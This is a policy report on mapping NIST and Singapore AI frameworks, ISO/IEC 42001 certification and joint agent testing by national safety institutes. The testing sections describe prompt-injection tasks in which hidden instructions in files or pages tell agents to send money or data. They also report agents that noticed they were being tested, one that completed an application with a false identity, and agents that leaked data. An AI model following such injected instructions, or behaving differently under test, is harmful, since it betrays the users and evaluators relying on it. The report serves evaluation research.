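The 2025 table has a row for each of 212 NIST actions, and every row contains at least one AI Verify item. Accountability 9.10.1 appears in 19 rows and is the only item in 18 of them. Safety 4.9.1, on content provenance, appears in 16 rows, and Accountability 9.5.4, on incident management, appears in 15. These three items never share a row, so together they appear in 50 of the 212 rows, almost a quarter.

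Item 9.10.1 is about getting feedback from people outside the development team. The NIST actions listed beside it are more varied and include setting aside time and money for outreach, checking that test data represent the real users, testing whether users can follow the instructions, and using the results of feedback exercises when deciding whether to release a system.

IMDA probably drew on the Profile when it extended AI Verify to generative AI, and folded many separate NIST actions into a few long items. The Profile is from 2024, and this edition of AI Verify has a 2025 copyright notice. The two also share wording. IMDA's sentence about overriding "the GAI's decisions" is nearly the same as NIST's, down to the abbreviation for generative AI. In 9.10.1, IMDA also refers to "subtle shifts in quality or alignment", a phrase from another NIST action in the table. This borrowing would also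 explain why no row is empty.

Borrowing another government's recommendations in this way is a form of agreement, and it leaves companies with less to reconcile, with or without a crosswalk table. However, IMDA provides one set of tick boxes for NIST's 19 separate suggestions. A "Yes" beside 9.10.1 therefore doesn't show whether a company has done all 19 or only three, unless the company explains its answer in the space provided.

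In MP-3.4-004, NIST suggests separating tests of human proficiency from tests of the AI's capabilities. In 9.10.1, IMDA mentions both kinds of test, but only as examples of activities that can produce feedback. Suppose the invoice firm sends 100 fraudulent invoices through its system. The agent catches 60, and an experienced clerk catches 35 of the rest. If the firm reports only that the system caught 95, it might still satisfy 9.10.1, but a customer with a less careful clerk would badly overestimate its protection, which is the mistake NIST's action is meant to prevent.

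Matching items can also differ in their conditions. NIST suggests verifying that the people who run feedback exercises on a model did not help develop it. IMDA asks for nearly the same check, but only "where applicable". A company that decides the check doesn't apply can complete the Singapore item without taking NIST's suggested action.

Many-to-one tables also give odd results when read in reverse. The table lists Accountability 9.1.1 beside both NIST's action on independent evaluations and its action on acceptable use policies, and the item fits the second well. A reader who went from NIST to AI Verify and back could start with an independent evaluation and end with a usage policy. Joining two crosswalks through a shared framework carries the same risk, and the joined table would look as official as the originals.

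### The single row on human oversight

Only one of the 212 rows, MS-4.2-004, maps to AI Verify's principle of human agency and oversight, compared with 13 of the 19 rows in the 2023 table. The two tables cover different NIST documents, and the 2023 rows were so broad that almost any principle could appear in most of them, so the drop does not necessarily reflect less attention to human control.

Part of the cause is on the American side. The Profile covers only some of NIST's subcategories, and NIST tells organisations to apply the general AI RMF as well. The Profile has no actions for Map 3.5, NIST's main subcategory on processes for human oversight, so the 2025 table can't show how AI Verify relates to it. The 2023 table does, but only in the old numbering.

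The rest is due to IMDA's choices. The Profile does have five actions under Govern 3.2, which covers roles and responsibilities for overseeing AI. IMDA paired four of them with its general item on AI policy and the fifth with an item on security risks. It did not use AI Verify's item 10.3.1, under which companies define the human's role in controlling the system, with routes for escalating high-risk cases. That item is one of the most useful in the framework for an agent that pays bills.

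The table omits 54 of AI Verify's 112 items. Six of these apply only to older kinds of AI, but the other 48 also apply to generative systems. Every item under the reproducibility principle is missing, including 3.4.1, under which a company logs the system's inputs and outputs and records whether a person accepted or rejected its recommendations. The table includes no explanation for the omissions. Some of the missing items may have no counterpart in the Profile, but others, such as 10.3.1, seem to have one.

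### Singapore's agent framework has no NIST crosswalk

Neither version 1.0 (January 2026) nor version 1.5 of Singapore's agent framework contains a crosswalk to NIST, although trade coverage has described the framework as containing one. Version 1.0 also cites no NIST document.

NIST's list of crosswalks includes no agent-specific mapping. Its newest entries date from August 2025, five months before the agent framework came out. The mistaken belief that such a mapping exists probably comes from confusing two IMDA publications. AI Verify has crosswalks to NIST and recommends the AI RMF as a reference for security risk assessments, but it is a separate document from the agent framework.

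AI Verify and the NIST framework are therefore at level 2 (mapped requirements) of the four-level scale for AI in general and for generative AI. The agent framework hasn't reached that level. An agent crosswalk would also need a finished US text to map to, and NIST's work on agent identity has only reached design principles.

The existing tables can't fill this gap because the frameworks they map contain little about delegated action. The Profile lists "autonomous agents" among security threats, but NIST wrote most of the Profile's suggestions for systems that produce content. Item 9.6.1 of AI Verify calls for detailed access control, but the permissions it lists are for people, such as permission to launch a training job. Neither framework has an item on how much money a system may move without approval.

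### What NIST's listing means

NIST lists both Singapore tables on its *Crosswalk Documents* web page, but states that listing a crosswalk does not imply endorsement of the other framework, so the listing is not official American acceptance of AI Verify. NIST also states that a listing does not imply that either framework comprehensively covers the other.

NIST's conditions for listing a crosswalk are modest. The other framework must be free to use online, and the crosswalk must reflect the AI RMF accurately and not advertise a product or service. NIST staff check submissions against these conditions. A reviewer might therefore notice if IMDA had misquoted a NIST action, but does not have to decide whether completing 9.1.1 amounts to an independent evaluation. Companies and trade groups can also submit crosswalks, as Microsoft and the software industry group BSA have done.

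FPF describes the 2023 crosswalk as a guide to how "adopting one framework can be used to meet the criteria of the other". NIST's disclaimer and the crosswalk's rows both support a weaker reading, in which work on one framework can contribute to the other but doesn't complete it. Since both frameworks are voluntary, no American or Singaporean regulator has waived a requirement because of either table.

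### Japan compared the words first, and Korea marked the gaps

Japan's AI Safety Institute published a crosswalk of terminology between the AI RMF and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024, and a crosswalk of concepts that September. It makes sense to compare terminology first, because if two countries mean different things by "risk" or "developer", even a carefully prepared table that pairs their clauses on developers' risks will mislead people.

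South Korea's crosswalk is more useful to a company than either Singapore table, mostly because it is written more candidly. The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a Korean standards and testing body, wrote *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2024) in consultation with NIST. TTA first pairs each of the 67 verification items in its guidebook on trustworthy AI with NIST subcategories, then looks for Korean items that match each of NIST's 72 subcategories.

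In the first pass, only four of the 67 Korean items have no NIST equivalent, among them a check for bias caused by the user interface. In the second, 19 of the 72 NIST subcategories have no Korean equivalent, including setting the organisation's risk tolerance, phasing out systems safely, and planning how to monitor a system after release. The first pass alone would suggest that the frameworks overlap almost completely.

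TTA also uses an asterisk to mark pairs in which the Korean item covers only part of a broader NIST subcategory. It links these pairs in the first table but not in the second, which shows a Korean company that completing the item does not cover the whole NIST subcategory.

The Korean table is still limited to the general AI RMF and doesn't cover the Profile or agents. In places it also matches several Korean items to one subcategory. Eleven items, including advice to avoid technical terms that users won't understand, appear beside Measure 2.9, which is about explaining and documenting a model. TTA also had an easier job than IMDA, because it compared 67 items with 72 subcategories, while IMDA had to deal with 212 actions.

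### What the invoice firm gains

FPF argues for crosswalks mainly on grounds of cost. A company active in Singapore and the United States can reuse its work instead of starting again for each framework, and the two governments show that they can find a common language. Defenders also say that comparing two frameworks reveals what each lacks.

The first argument holds up fairly well for the invoice firm. If the American customer's questionnaire follows the Profile, the firm can strike out many questions at once, because it rents its model and NIST accepts that actions for developers may not apply to deployers. For much of the rest, the firm can use the 2025 table to find the right folder quickly. It could offer one incident plan, written for Accountability 9.5.4, as a starting point for all 15 rows where that item appears. Many-to-one mapping is an advantage here, as long as someone checks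 that the plan covers each action.

The 2025 table is much worse at showing gaps. Every row has an entry, so nothing warns the firm that its toxicity tests don't cover prompt injection. The firm could also overlook some of its best evidence. A customer worried about wrong payments would want to see how often clerks rejected the agent's proposals, and the firm may already have that record under item 3.4.1, which the table omits. The Korean method would have caught at least that omission, because a pass starting from AI Verify would have reached 3.4.1.

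The crosswalk also doesn't change the kind of evidence the customer gets. A company can complete AI Verify itself or have an outside auditor validate the answers. If the invoice firm assessed itself, it can use the table to present that self-assessment under the NIST framework's headings, but no one else has checked the agent. A careful customer would still ask for the test results, and probably for a trial with its own invoices.

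IMDA could fix much of this without negotiating with anyone. It could add a column to the 2025 table showing whether each AI Verify item covers the NIST action fully, partly or hardly at all, and publish a second table that starts from AI Verify items and maps them to NIST actions. The firm would then know which answers to improve before sending them, and the customer would know which ones to question.

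## ISO/IEC 42001: one certificate for many countries

Since a crosswalk gives a customer so little information, the invoice firm could offer a certificate instead. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard for organisations that build, sell or use AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023, and accreditation programmes in Singapore, the Netherlands and the United States all use the same text. The certificate is good evidence of how a company organises its AI work, but much weaker evidence of what an agent will do with a bank account. At the start of 2026, the global arrangement for accepting certificates across borders also had no category for AI.

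### What the firm would have to do

Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements, in the order that ISO uses for all its management system standards. The firm's directors decide which activities the management system covers, adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff assess the risks, choose how to treat them, and assess how each AI system could affect individuals and society. The firm also has to train people, keep records, carry out its plans, audit itself, report the results to its directors and correct any problems.

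If the agent pays a supplier twice, an auditor would ask whether anyone noticed, whether the firm found the cause, and whether it checked that the fix worked. No clause sets an acceptable number of duplicate payments, so a firm with a mediocre agent can pass if it handles errors well. A firm without records can't pass, however good its agent is.

Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups, from AI policy to relations with suppliers and customers. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk*, which pairs the standard with Singapore's testing framework, gives the controls' titles. The firm compares its own risk treatments with this list and writes a "statement of applicability", which records the controls it uses and its reasons for leaving out any others. It can also add its own controls. Since the invoice firm rents its model, it might exclude some of the controls on preparing training data, and an auditor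 would probably accept that.

The firm also sets the scope of the certificate. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* answers a question about certifying a single department by describing the standard's concept of an organisation as quite flexible. The invoice firm could therefore certify the team behind its customer service chatbot, leave out the invoice agent, and still truthfully call itself certified. The customer in Hamburg should read the scope on the certificate first.

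### Who checks the certifier

A certification body audits the firm in two stages. Its auditors first read the firm's documents to see whether it is ready, then interview staff and sample records to see whether people do what the documents describe. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit in each year between full audits.

The firm pays the certifier, so the certifier has a reason to be lenient. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, deals with part of this problem. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS* (2026), from India's accreditation body, reproduces the clause that bans certifiers from giving clients company-specific consultancy or recommending specific solutions for their AI systems. An auditor who thinks the agent's payment limit is too high may record a finding but may not design a better limit.

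ISO/IEC 42006 also covers auditors' competence. EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025) explains that it builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rulebook for bodies that certify management systems, so that certifiers have the knowledge to assess organisations that develop, deploy or offer AI. ISO/IEC 42006 came out in mid-2025, a year and a half after 42001, and some accreditors started before then. Singapore's accreditor opened its programme in February 2025, according to SAC's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025). Sartoretto's *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (2025) describes how Canada accredited its first certifier against a draft and later moved it to the final text. A certificate from early 2025 may therefore have been issued under looser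 rules than one from 2026.

The rules have since converged. In November 2025, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies made ISO/IEC 42006 mandatory for accrediting AI certifiers (EA, 2025). The American accreditor, ANAB, also uses it, alongside a rule of its own (ANAB, *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*).

Accreditation bodies in turn check one another. The Asia-Pacific association, APAC (2025), requires a new applicant to have operated fully for at least three years and accredited at least two certifiers in every field it applies for. Evaluators from other countries' accreditation bodies then read its files and watch its assessors at work. They return at least every four years.

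These layers make it harder for a careless certifier to stay in business, but they also leave the final sign-off several steps removed from the agent. Foreign evaluators watch Singapore's assessors, who watch the certifier's auditors, who read the firm's records about the agent. None of them has to test the agent itself, for example by sending it an invoice.

### Whether the global arrangement covers AI

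Until the end of 2025, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran the global arrangement for certifiers, and a sister body, ILAC, ran the one for laboratories. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) took over from both and launched its own recognition arrangement. Singapore's accreditor is a full member, according to SAC (2026).

IAF's *Scopes* describes two degrees of recognition under the arrangement. Under a main scope, such as management system certification, certificates are "equally reliable" because the certifiers meet a common standard. Under a sub-scope, they are "equivalent" because the certified organisations also meet a common standard. IAF's last list has sub-scopes for information security (ISO/IEC 27001), food safety and anti-bribery systems, but none for ISO/IEC 42001.

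The merger of IAF and ILAC into Global ACI didn't change that. Global ACI's *Approved Resolutions Second General Assembly* (2025) admitted accreditation bodies for the scopes that IAF and ILAC had published by 31 December 2025, so AI certificates began 2026 with only the general kind of recognition. ANAB's *International Recognition*, which already uses the Global ACI name, lists 27001 as a sub-scope but not 42001.

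Adding a standard can take years. In December 2024, IAF members voted to include the anti-bribery standard, first published in 2016, and a compliance standard from 2021.

The Asia-Pacific region moved faster. In September 2025, APAC listed both 42001 and 42006 among the standards in its own arrangement (APAC, 2025). Each signatory must treat the others' accreditations as equivalent to its own in the fields for which it has recognition. An accreditor still has to qualify for the AI field separately, so the listing alone doesn't make a Singapore certificate equivalent to an Australian one.

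The link between Singapore and Germany is weaker. DAkkS, the German accreditation body, attended Global ACI's April meeting only as an observer (DAkkS, 2026). It had said it intended to join, but the decision belonged to Germany's economy ministry and depended on changes to the new organisation's statutes. EA had asked for such changes on behalf of the European bodies (EA, 2026), and members were due to vote on them in June. In the meantime, Germany remained part of the separate European arrangement, to which Singapore doesn't belong.

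Even full membership wouldn't oblige anyone in Hamburg to accept the certificate. DAkkS says the arrangement leads to mutual recognition only where a law or a contract refers to it. Global ACI's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026) therefore offers a model clause for regulations and purchasing documents, which calls for certificates from bodies whose accreditor has signed the arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope". If a buyer copied that clause for 42001, a strict reading would exclude certificates from any body whose accreditor lacks an AI sub-scope. The Hamburg customer would do better to ask for a certifier accredited for 42001 itself.

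Certifiers haven't relied on the arrangement either. In March 2026 BSI (2026), a British certifier, announced American accreditation for 42001 in addition to its British and Dutch accreditations. If customers everywhere accepted one accreditation, the other two would add little. The extra accreditations are partly marketing, since BSI advertised being the first to hold all three, but they probably also serve customers who look for a familiar national mark.

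On the four-level scale, ISO/IEC 42001 has reached level 3 (comparable evidence). Auditors in several countries have used the same method, so a German reader can compare a Singapore certificate with a Dutch one. A private buyer can raise it to level 4 for a single sale.

### Would an auditor look at the agent's access to the bank?

All the national guidelines for agents recommend limiting what an agent can access. None of the 38 control titles in Annex A mentions agents or permissions, so an auditor would have to assess those limits indirectly. These are the most likely ways to do so for the invoice agent.

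| Control in Annex A | What the firm could show | Does it force a limit on the agent's tools? |
|---|---|---|
| A.4.4 Tooling resources | A list of the software used to build and run the agent | No, the firm only has to document it |
| A.6.2.2 Requirements and specification | A rule that the agent can't send more than €5,000 without approval | Only if the firm wrote such a rule |
| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation | A test in which the payment software blocked a larger transfer | Only if the firm chose to test this |
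| A.6.2.8 Recording of event logs | A record of the agent's calls to the bank | No, though it could reveal misuse later |
| A.9.4 Intended use | A statement that the agent pays approved invoices and does nothing else | Indirectly, since the auditor can ask why it needs wider access |

An agent's risks enter the audit most reliably through the risk assessment in clause 6. Suppose a firm records that a forged invoice could trick its payment agent into paying a thief, and chooses a payment cap as the treatment. The auditor then has to look for the cap and for evidence that it works. A second firm, whose agent also makes payments, records only that the agent might write rude emails. A good auditor would object that the assessment omits payment risks, but a weaker one could check only that the firm had followed its own procedure, and the two firms could end up with identical certificates.

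Even at the first firm, the auditor would see the cap as it stood on the day of the visit and would not be required to test it with forged invoices. If the firm widened the agent's access a month later, the certificate would stay valid, and the auditor might not return for most of a year.

ISO/IEC 27001 is more useful for this control. Its annex has specific controls on access rights, including privileged ones, and the standard already has a sub-scope in the global arrangement. A customer worried mainly about what the agent can access should ask for both certificates and check that the agent falls within the scope of each.

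### A meeting point for other frameworks

ISO/IEC 42001 also gives national frameworks a common text to map to, so each framework needs only one mapping table. In Singapore, the AI Verify Foundation has a table that pairs AI Verify with Annex A of the standard. In the United States, NIST hosts one that pairs the subcategories of its own framework with the final draft of 42001, including Annex B, which gives guidance on each control.

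In principle, the firm could use 42001 to match an American question to an answer from Singapore's framework. This works well for suppliers. Govern 6.1, NIST's subcategory on third-party risks, maps to the 42001 controls on allocating responsibilities and on suppliers, which map to a short series of items under AI Verify's accountability principle.

The mapping works badly for security. Measure 2.7, on security and resilience, maps to seven places in Annex B, none specifically about security. One is the documentation of design and development. AI Verify Foundation's table puts that control in a row with six others, and the row points to items under nine headings. A customer who asked how the agent resists attack would be sent to most of the framework, including the items on fairness.

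Both tables also need correcting. NIST's labels code B.2.2 "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another. AI Verify Foundation's still uses the heading that IMDA has since dropped, and it has no rows for clauses 4 to 10. Those clauses include the internal audit and the directors' review, which a management system must have to be certified, so a company that has completed AI Verify still has a good deal to do before it can pass a 42001 audit.

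ISO/IEC 42005 is a companion standard on assessing an AI system's impact on people. A third table, NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005*, shows its gaps more openly. It is based on a draft and leaves eight of the 19 NIST categories blank, including all of Manage and every category on third-party software and data. These blanks clearly indicate that a firm that rents its model won't get answers about the model's developer from an impact assessment.

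### Why the EU is writing its own standard

Europe has adopted 42001 as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, according to iTeh Standards' *March 2026* (2026), but that doesn't let a company use the standard to prove compliance with the AI Act. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted a separate standard for Article 17, prEN 18286.

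Their main reason is that 42001 focuses on the organisation, while the Act focuses on the product. Under 42001, a company chooses which of its activities to include and weighs risks against its own objectives. Under the Act, a company that sells software for sorting job applications can't leave that software out, and the relevant risks are those to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act also imposes duties towards public authorities, such as reporting serious incidents. Annex A of 42001 includes a control on communicating incidents, but it doesn't set the Act's deadlines or specify which authority to notify.

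ISO/IEC 42001 partly overlaps with the European requirements. Four controls in Annex A deal with impact assessments, including the effects on individuals and society, and a certified company could reuse its training records, internal audits and much of its documentation. But because the EU has kept its legal test specific, one certificate no longer serves for all markets. A Singapore company that sold a recruitment agent in Germany would still need to meet European requirements that its certificate didn't cover.

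CEN and CENELEC opened prEN 18286 to public enquiry on 30 October 2025, the first of their AI Act standards to reach that stage, and aimed to have it ready by the end of 2026. After publication, the Commission would still have to check and cite it. The high-risk duties have been postponed to December 2027, which gives companies some time to prepare, though not much if the citation comes late. The invoice firm can ignore the new standard as long as its agent stays outside the high-risk uses.

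### Britain's security code and ISO's work on agents

A British code comes closer to what an agent needs. In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, with 13 principles, and took it to ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology. ETSI has members well beyond the EU, so the UK could still work through it after Brexit. In April 2025 ETSI turned the code into a technical specification. National standards bodies then approved a revised version as a European standard, EN 304 223, which ETSI announced in January 2026.

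Under EN 304 223, when an AI system interacts with other systems, developers and operators must grant it only the permissions its function requires, and must assess the risk. An assessor using the standard would have to ask why an invoice agent can edit suppliers' bank details. Under 42001, that question comes up only if the firm's risk assessment covers it or an alert auditor asks.

One country's code became a common European text in about a year, without a crosswalk, because the other countries adopted its content instead of comparing it with their own. But the standard is voluntary, and following it doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Assessors also still need to apply the shared requirements in the same way.

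ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 vocabulary standard from ISO and IEC's joint committee on AI (SC 42), defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve goals. The definition is broad enough to cover a robot vacuum cleaner, so it gives an auditor little help in assessing an agent that makes payments on a user's behalf. The committee's standards on management systems, impact assessment and certifiers contain no requirements specific to agents. ISO normally allows 18 to 36 months to develop a standard, and companies that sell agents change their products many times in that period.

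Accreditors have started to discuss agents, though mainly as tools for themselves. In October 2025, EA, the European association of accreditation bodies, held a workshop on how these bodies could use AI in their own work. The workshop drew almost 200 participants to each of its two parts and included a session on "the agent revolution".

### Does certification reward paperwork?

Critics of management system standards have long argued that companies learn to produce the documents without changing how they work. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland, for example, approved the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, for years while PIP filled implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from the auditors. An agent firm could meet the standard without hiding anything if it wrote a thorough policy and held every meeting on time. It could still sell an agent that accepts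 one forged invoice in ten, as long as it had recorded that rate and decided to tolerate it.

Certifiers reply that the worst certificates come from unaccredited certifiers. Jose Costa of MHM Advisory, the first certifier that Canada accredited for 42001, told Sartoretto that cheap, unaccredited certificates come with no independent check of the certifier's competence or impartiality. That is a fair warning to buyers, but it doesn't answer the critics, because PIP's certifier was large and officially recognised.

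A test result applies to one version of an agent, and if the firm rents the agent's underlying model, the developer may replace that model next month. A firm with a working management system would notice the change, retest the agent and hold back the update if payments went wrong. Because agents can change this often, a customer needs evidence of the firm's management practices as well as its latest test scores.

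Few figures on uptake exist, and some come from companies that sell certification. When it announced its British and Dutch accreditations, BSI cited a survey in which 26% of respondents said their organisation was taking steps to align with 42001. Alignment requires much less than certification, and a company could achieve it by drafting a policy. Accredited audits were also slow to become available in some countries. Britain's accreditor, UKAS, gave its first accreditation for the standard to BSI in late 2025, almost two years after ISO and IEC published it.

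The Canadian accreditor's experience suggests that adding requirements for specific uses could make the certificate more useful for agents. Before ISO and IEC published 42001, the accreditor ran a pilot with two tracks, one auditing organisations and the other reviewing individual AI products and services. Sartoretto reports that 42001 turned out to be "intentionally general", and that in higher-risk settings it needs an added scheme with testable criteria and sampling rules, as in food safety and forestry. A scheme for payment agents could state how many forged invoices an auditor must send, how many wrong payments mean failure, and which model changes require a new test.

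## Joint testing of AI agents by national safety institutes

An audit scheme for AI agents, such as one that sends forged invoices to a payment agent, would be useful abroad only if different testers who followed it got similar scores. Government testing institutes have been studying how to test agents since 2025. In their largest joint exercise, they tested agents on fraud, data leaks and computer security. In 2026, the institutes of Singapore and South Korea ran the same tasks on the same models in separately built systems. On one set of tasks, one model had a perfect run 58% of the time in Singapore and 35% in South Korea.

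### The network and the American role

The institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Of the invoice firm's three foreign markets, the United States is a member in its own right, Germany takes part through the EU, and China isn't a member.

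The network has no regulatory power, so it cannot approve an agent, order a recall or oblige one member to accept another's findings. The UK government describes the network's aims in purely scientific terms. Some members have more authority at home, such as the EU's AI Office, which helps enforce the AI Act. But a poor score in a joint exercise has no legal effect on any product.

According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which traces each member's role in all three published exercises, the United States led the first, a pilot in November 2024, with Britain and Singapore, but did not take part in the third, on agents. The American contribution to the agent exercise was the version of a security benchmark that the testers used, which CAISI, NIST's AI centre, had written.

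The Americans remained active in the network afterwards. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI with founding the network and hosting the December 2025 meeting, and gives "counter authoritarian influence" as one purpose of taking part. American ideas have so far influenced the network's methods, but no published record shows American testers testing agents alongside the others. In November 2026, NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026) reported that a US testing centre, apparently CAISI, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing reports. The invoice firm's American customer probably shouldn't wait for its own government to check a test from Singapore.

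### What the testers asked the agents to do

The network published the results of the agent exercise in July 2025, when it met in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity.

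For the fraud and leakage strand, the testers assembled 156 tasks, mostly from public test sets. Some came from a test set for chatbots, where the testers changed requests for instructions into orders to carry them out. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on phishing, impersonation and other fraud. The agents used tools that roughly simulated email or banking services but moved no real money.

In some tasks the user was malicious and might ask the agent to find a fake passport. In others the user was innocent, but a file or web page the agent opened contained a hidden instruction to send away money or private data, as in the Hamburg case. A third group had no attacker, but the user asked for something vague or unwittingly risky, such as sending a document to someone who shared a name with another person in the address book.

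The institutes translated the tasks, and the 132 tools that the agents could call, from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They tested two unnamed models as agents. Model A was large, and its developer kept its weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) private. Model B was smaller, with published weights.

Human reviewers then read each trajectory (the full record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and final answer) and marked it pass or fail. To pass, an agent had to refuse a malicious user, ignore a hidden instruction while helping the innocent user, or handle a risky request safely, asking a question if necessary. Two other models, C and D, judged the same runs. Singapore kept the models' verdicts off the main scoring sheets to avoid influencing the reviewers.

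### Fewer than half of the runs passed

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate across languages | about 46% | about 23% |
| Worst language | about 33% | about 14% |
| Best language | about 57% (English) | about 35% (French) |

Across both models, about 40% of the English runs passed. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which also lists no American participant, reports on an earlier exercise with chatbots, in which the best combination of model and topic had a pass rate of 99%. The best combinations for agents reached 60% to 70%, below even the worst category in the chatbot exercise. The models, topics and languages differed, so Seah and colleagues treat the drop only as a sign that agents may be harder to make safe.

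An agent could fail by doing harm, by refusing an innocent request, or by being unable to operate the tools in a task with no attacker. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The 40% pass rate therefore doesn't mean that six runs in ten were dangerous, though a customer would also care whether an agent can do its job.

The participants were studying test methods, not ranking models, and the sample was too small to rank them anyway. Each model did each task once in each language, and different results on three tasks would change a score by about two percentage points. If the 156 tasks were a random sample, the margin of error on Model A's English score would be about eight points either way. The report's French chapter gives this score as 60% and its Canadian chapter gives it as 57.1%, and neither explains the difference.

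### Why the scores were hard to compare

Translation changed the tests. For the Hindi version, Singapore's translators replaced a Kenyan mobile payment service with an Indian one, and some references to IBANs (international bank account numbers) with UPI, India's instant payment system. These changes made the tasks more realistic for Indian users, but replacing IBANs with UPI also slightly changed what the agents had to do, because an IBAN identifies an account rather than a way of paying. Sometimes a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, and the tool stopped working.

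Tool failures could make an agent look safer. Model B passed 8 percentage points more of the data-leak tasks in Farsi than in English. The Canadian testers suspected that the model was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi. They expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as their capabilities improved. A German regulator who saw a good safety score for an agent tested in German would want to rule out the same explanation.

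One simulated tool, an imitation of the code-sharing site GitHub, rejected search commands that work on the real site. Some agents noticed that they were being tested. One completed an application with a false identity and then advised using such simulations responsibly. Agents also copied some hidden instructions as ordinary text instead of following them. This counted as a pass, but it may only show that the attack was badly designed.

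The model judges often disagreed with the human reviewers. Depending on the language, Model C's verdict differed in 15% to 36% of runs, and Model D's in 23% to 41%. In one task, a user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. The judges were usually more lenient than the reviewers, though stricter in Mandarin. The reviewers also disagreed with each other, for example over whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

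In the cybersecurity strand, testers from Britain, Australia and the EU ran two more models through sets of security puzzles, changing one setting at a time to see its effect. The choice of puzzle set affected the success rate most, while small changes to the prompt or tools barely mattered. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affected only one of the models, which the report identifies as Model E in its statistical analysis but as Model F in its conclusions. On the easier puzzle set, each model had mixed results on around half of the puzzles, solving them on some attempts and failing on others, so an institute that ran each puzzle once could get a noticeably different list of successes if it repeated the test.

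The main fraud and leakage results also don't show whether a second institute would have got the same scores, because Singapore ran all those tests on its own platform and sent the records to the other institutes for review. France and Korea ran only variations of the tests. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises, although Kenya wrote tasks and Canada analysed results. They argue that participants should get direct access to the models and lead part of the work. They recommend this because of unequal power, but it also matters for mutual recognition, since a government that has never run a test is poorly equipped to judge another government's tests.

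### Singapore and Korea built the same test twice

The Singapore and Korean institutes examined this gap by testing whether agents leak data during ordinary office work, with no attacker involved. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes the first round, in which the institutes made 660 runs with three models. The models handled data safely from start to finish in 57%, 36% and 14% of Singapore's runs, and in 35%, 14% and 3% of Korea's. The two institutes ranked the models in the same order, but a customer who required a score of at least 50% would have accepted the best model on Singapore's results and rejected it on Korea's.

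The institutes revised the tasks and repeated the test with a different set of models. The final report, from June 2026, is *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* by Baek, Noh and colleagues. Each institute contributed six scenarios, such as processing a refund, booking a flight or writing a public help page from internal records. In one, an assistant had to send a meeting summary to another company without mentioning that its employer was considering suing that company.

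Both institutes ran every scenario ten times with each of three models, for 720 runs in total. They used the same list of yes-or-no criteria for each scenario, and the same fourth model to judge the runs and play the human user. But each institute built its own software for running the agents and set up its own versions of the tools. Singapore stopped an agent after 60 steps, while Korea stopped one after 150 messages.

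The table shows the runs in which the agent did everything correctly and mishandled no data. The letters refer to different models from those in the 2025 exercise.

| Who wrote the scenarios | Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 10 of 60 (16.7%) | 9 of 60 (15.0%) |
| Singapore | B | 35 of 60 (58.3%) | 21 of 60 (35.0%) |
| Singapore | C | 14 of 60 (23.3%) | 16 of 60 (26.7%) |
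| Korea | A | 12 of 56 (21.4%) | 12 of 60 (20.0%) |
| Korea | B | 20 of 55 (36.4%) | 19 of 60 (31.7%) |
| Korea | C | 10 of 52 (19.2%) | 11 of 60 (18.3%) |

Baek and colleagues conclude that results are hard to reproduce with independently built systems. The table is a little more encouraging, since five of the six pairs differ by no more than five percentage points. The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios. Both institutes found that it handled data safely in almost every run, so they disagreed mainly about whether it had finished the task.

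Some of the close pairs differ in other ways. In the last row, Korea counted more perfect runs than Singapore but reported a lower percentage, because Singapore left out eight runs that had reached its step limit. For the same model and scenarios, Korea marked 19% of the safety criteria as not applicable, usually because the agent never reached the risky step, while Singapore marked only 2.5%. On Korea's scenarios, Model B met the most correctness criteria in Singapore's runs, but Model A met the most in Korea's.

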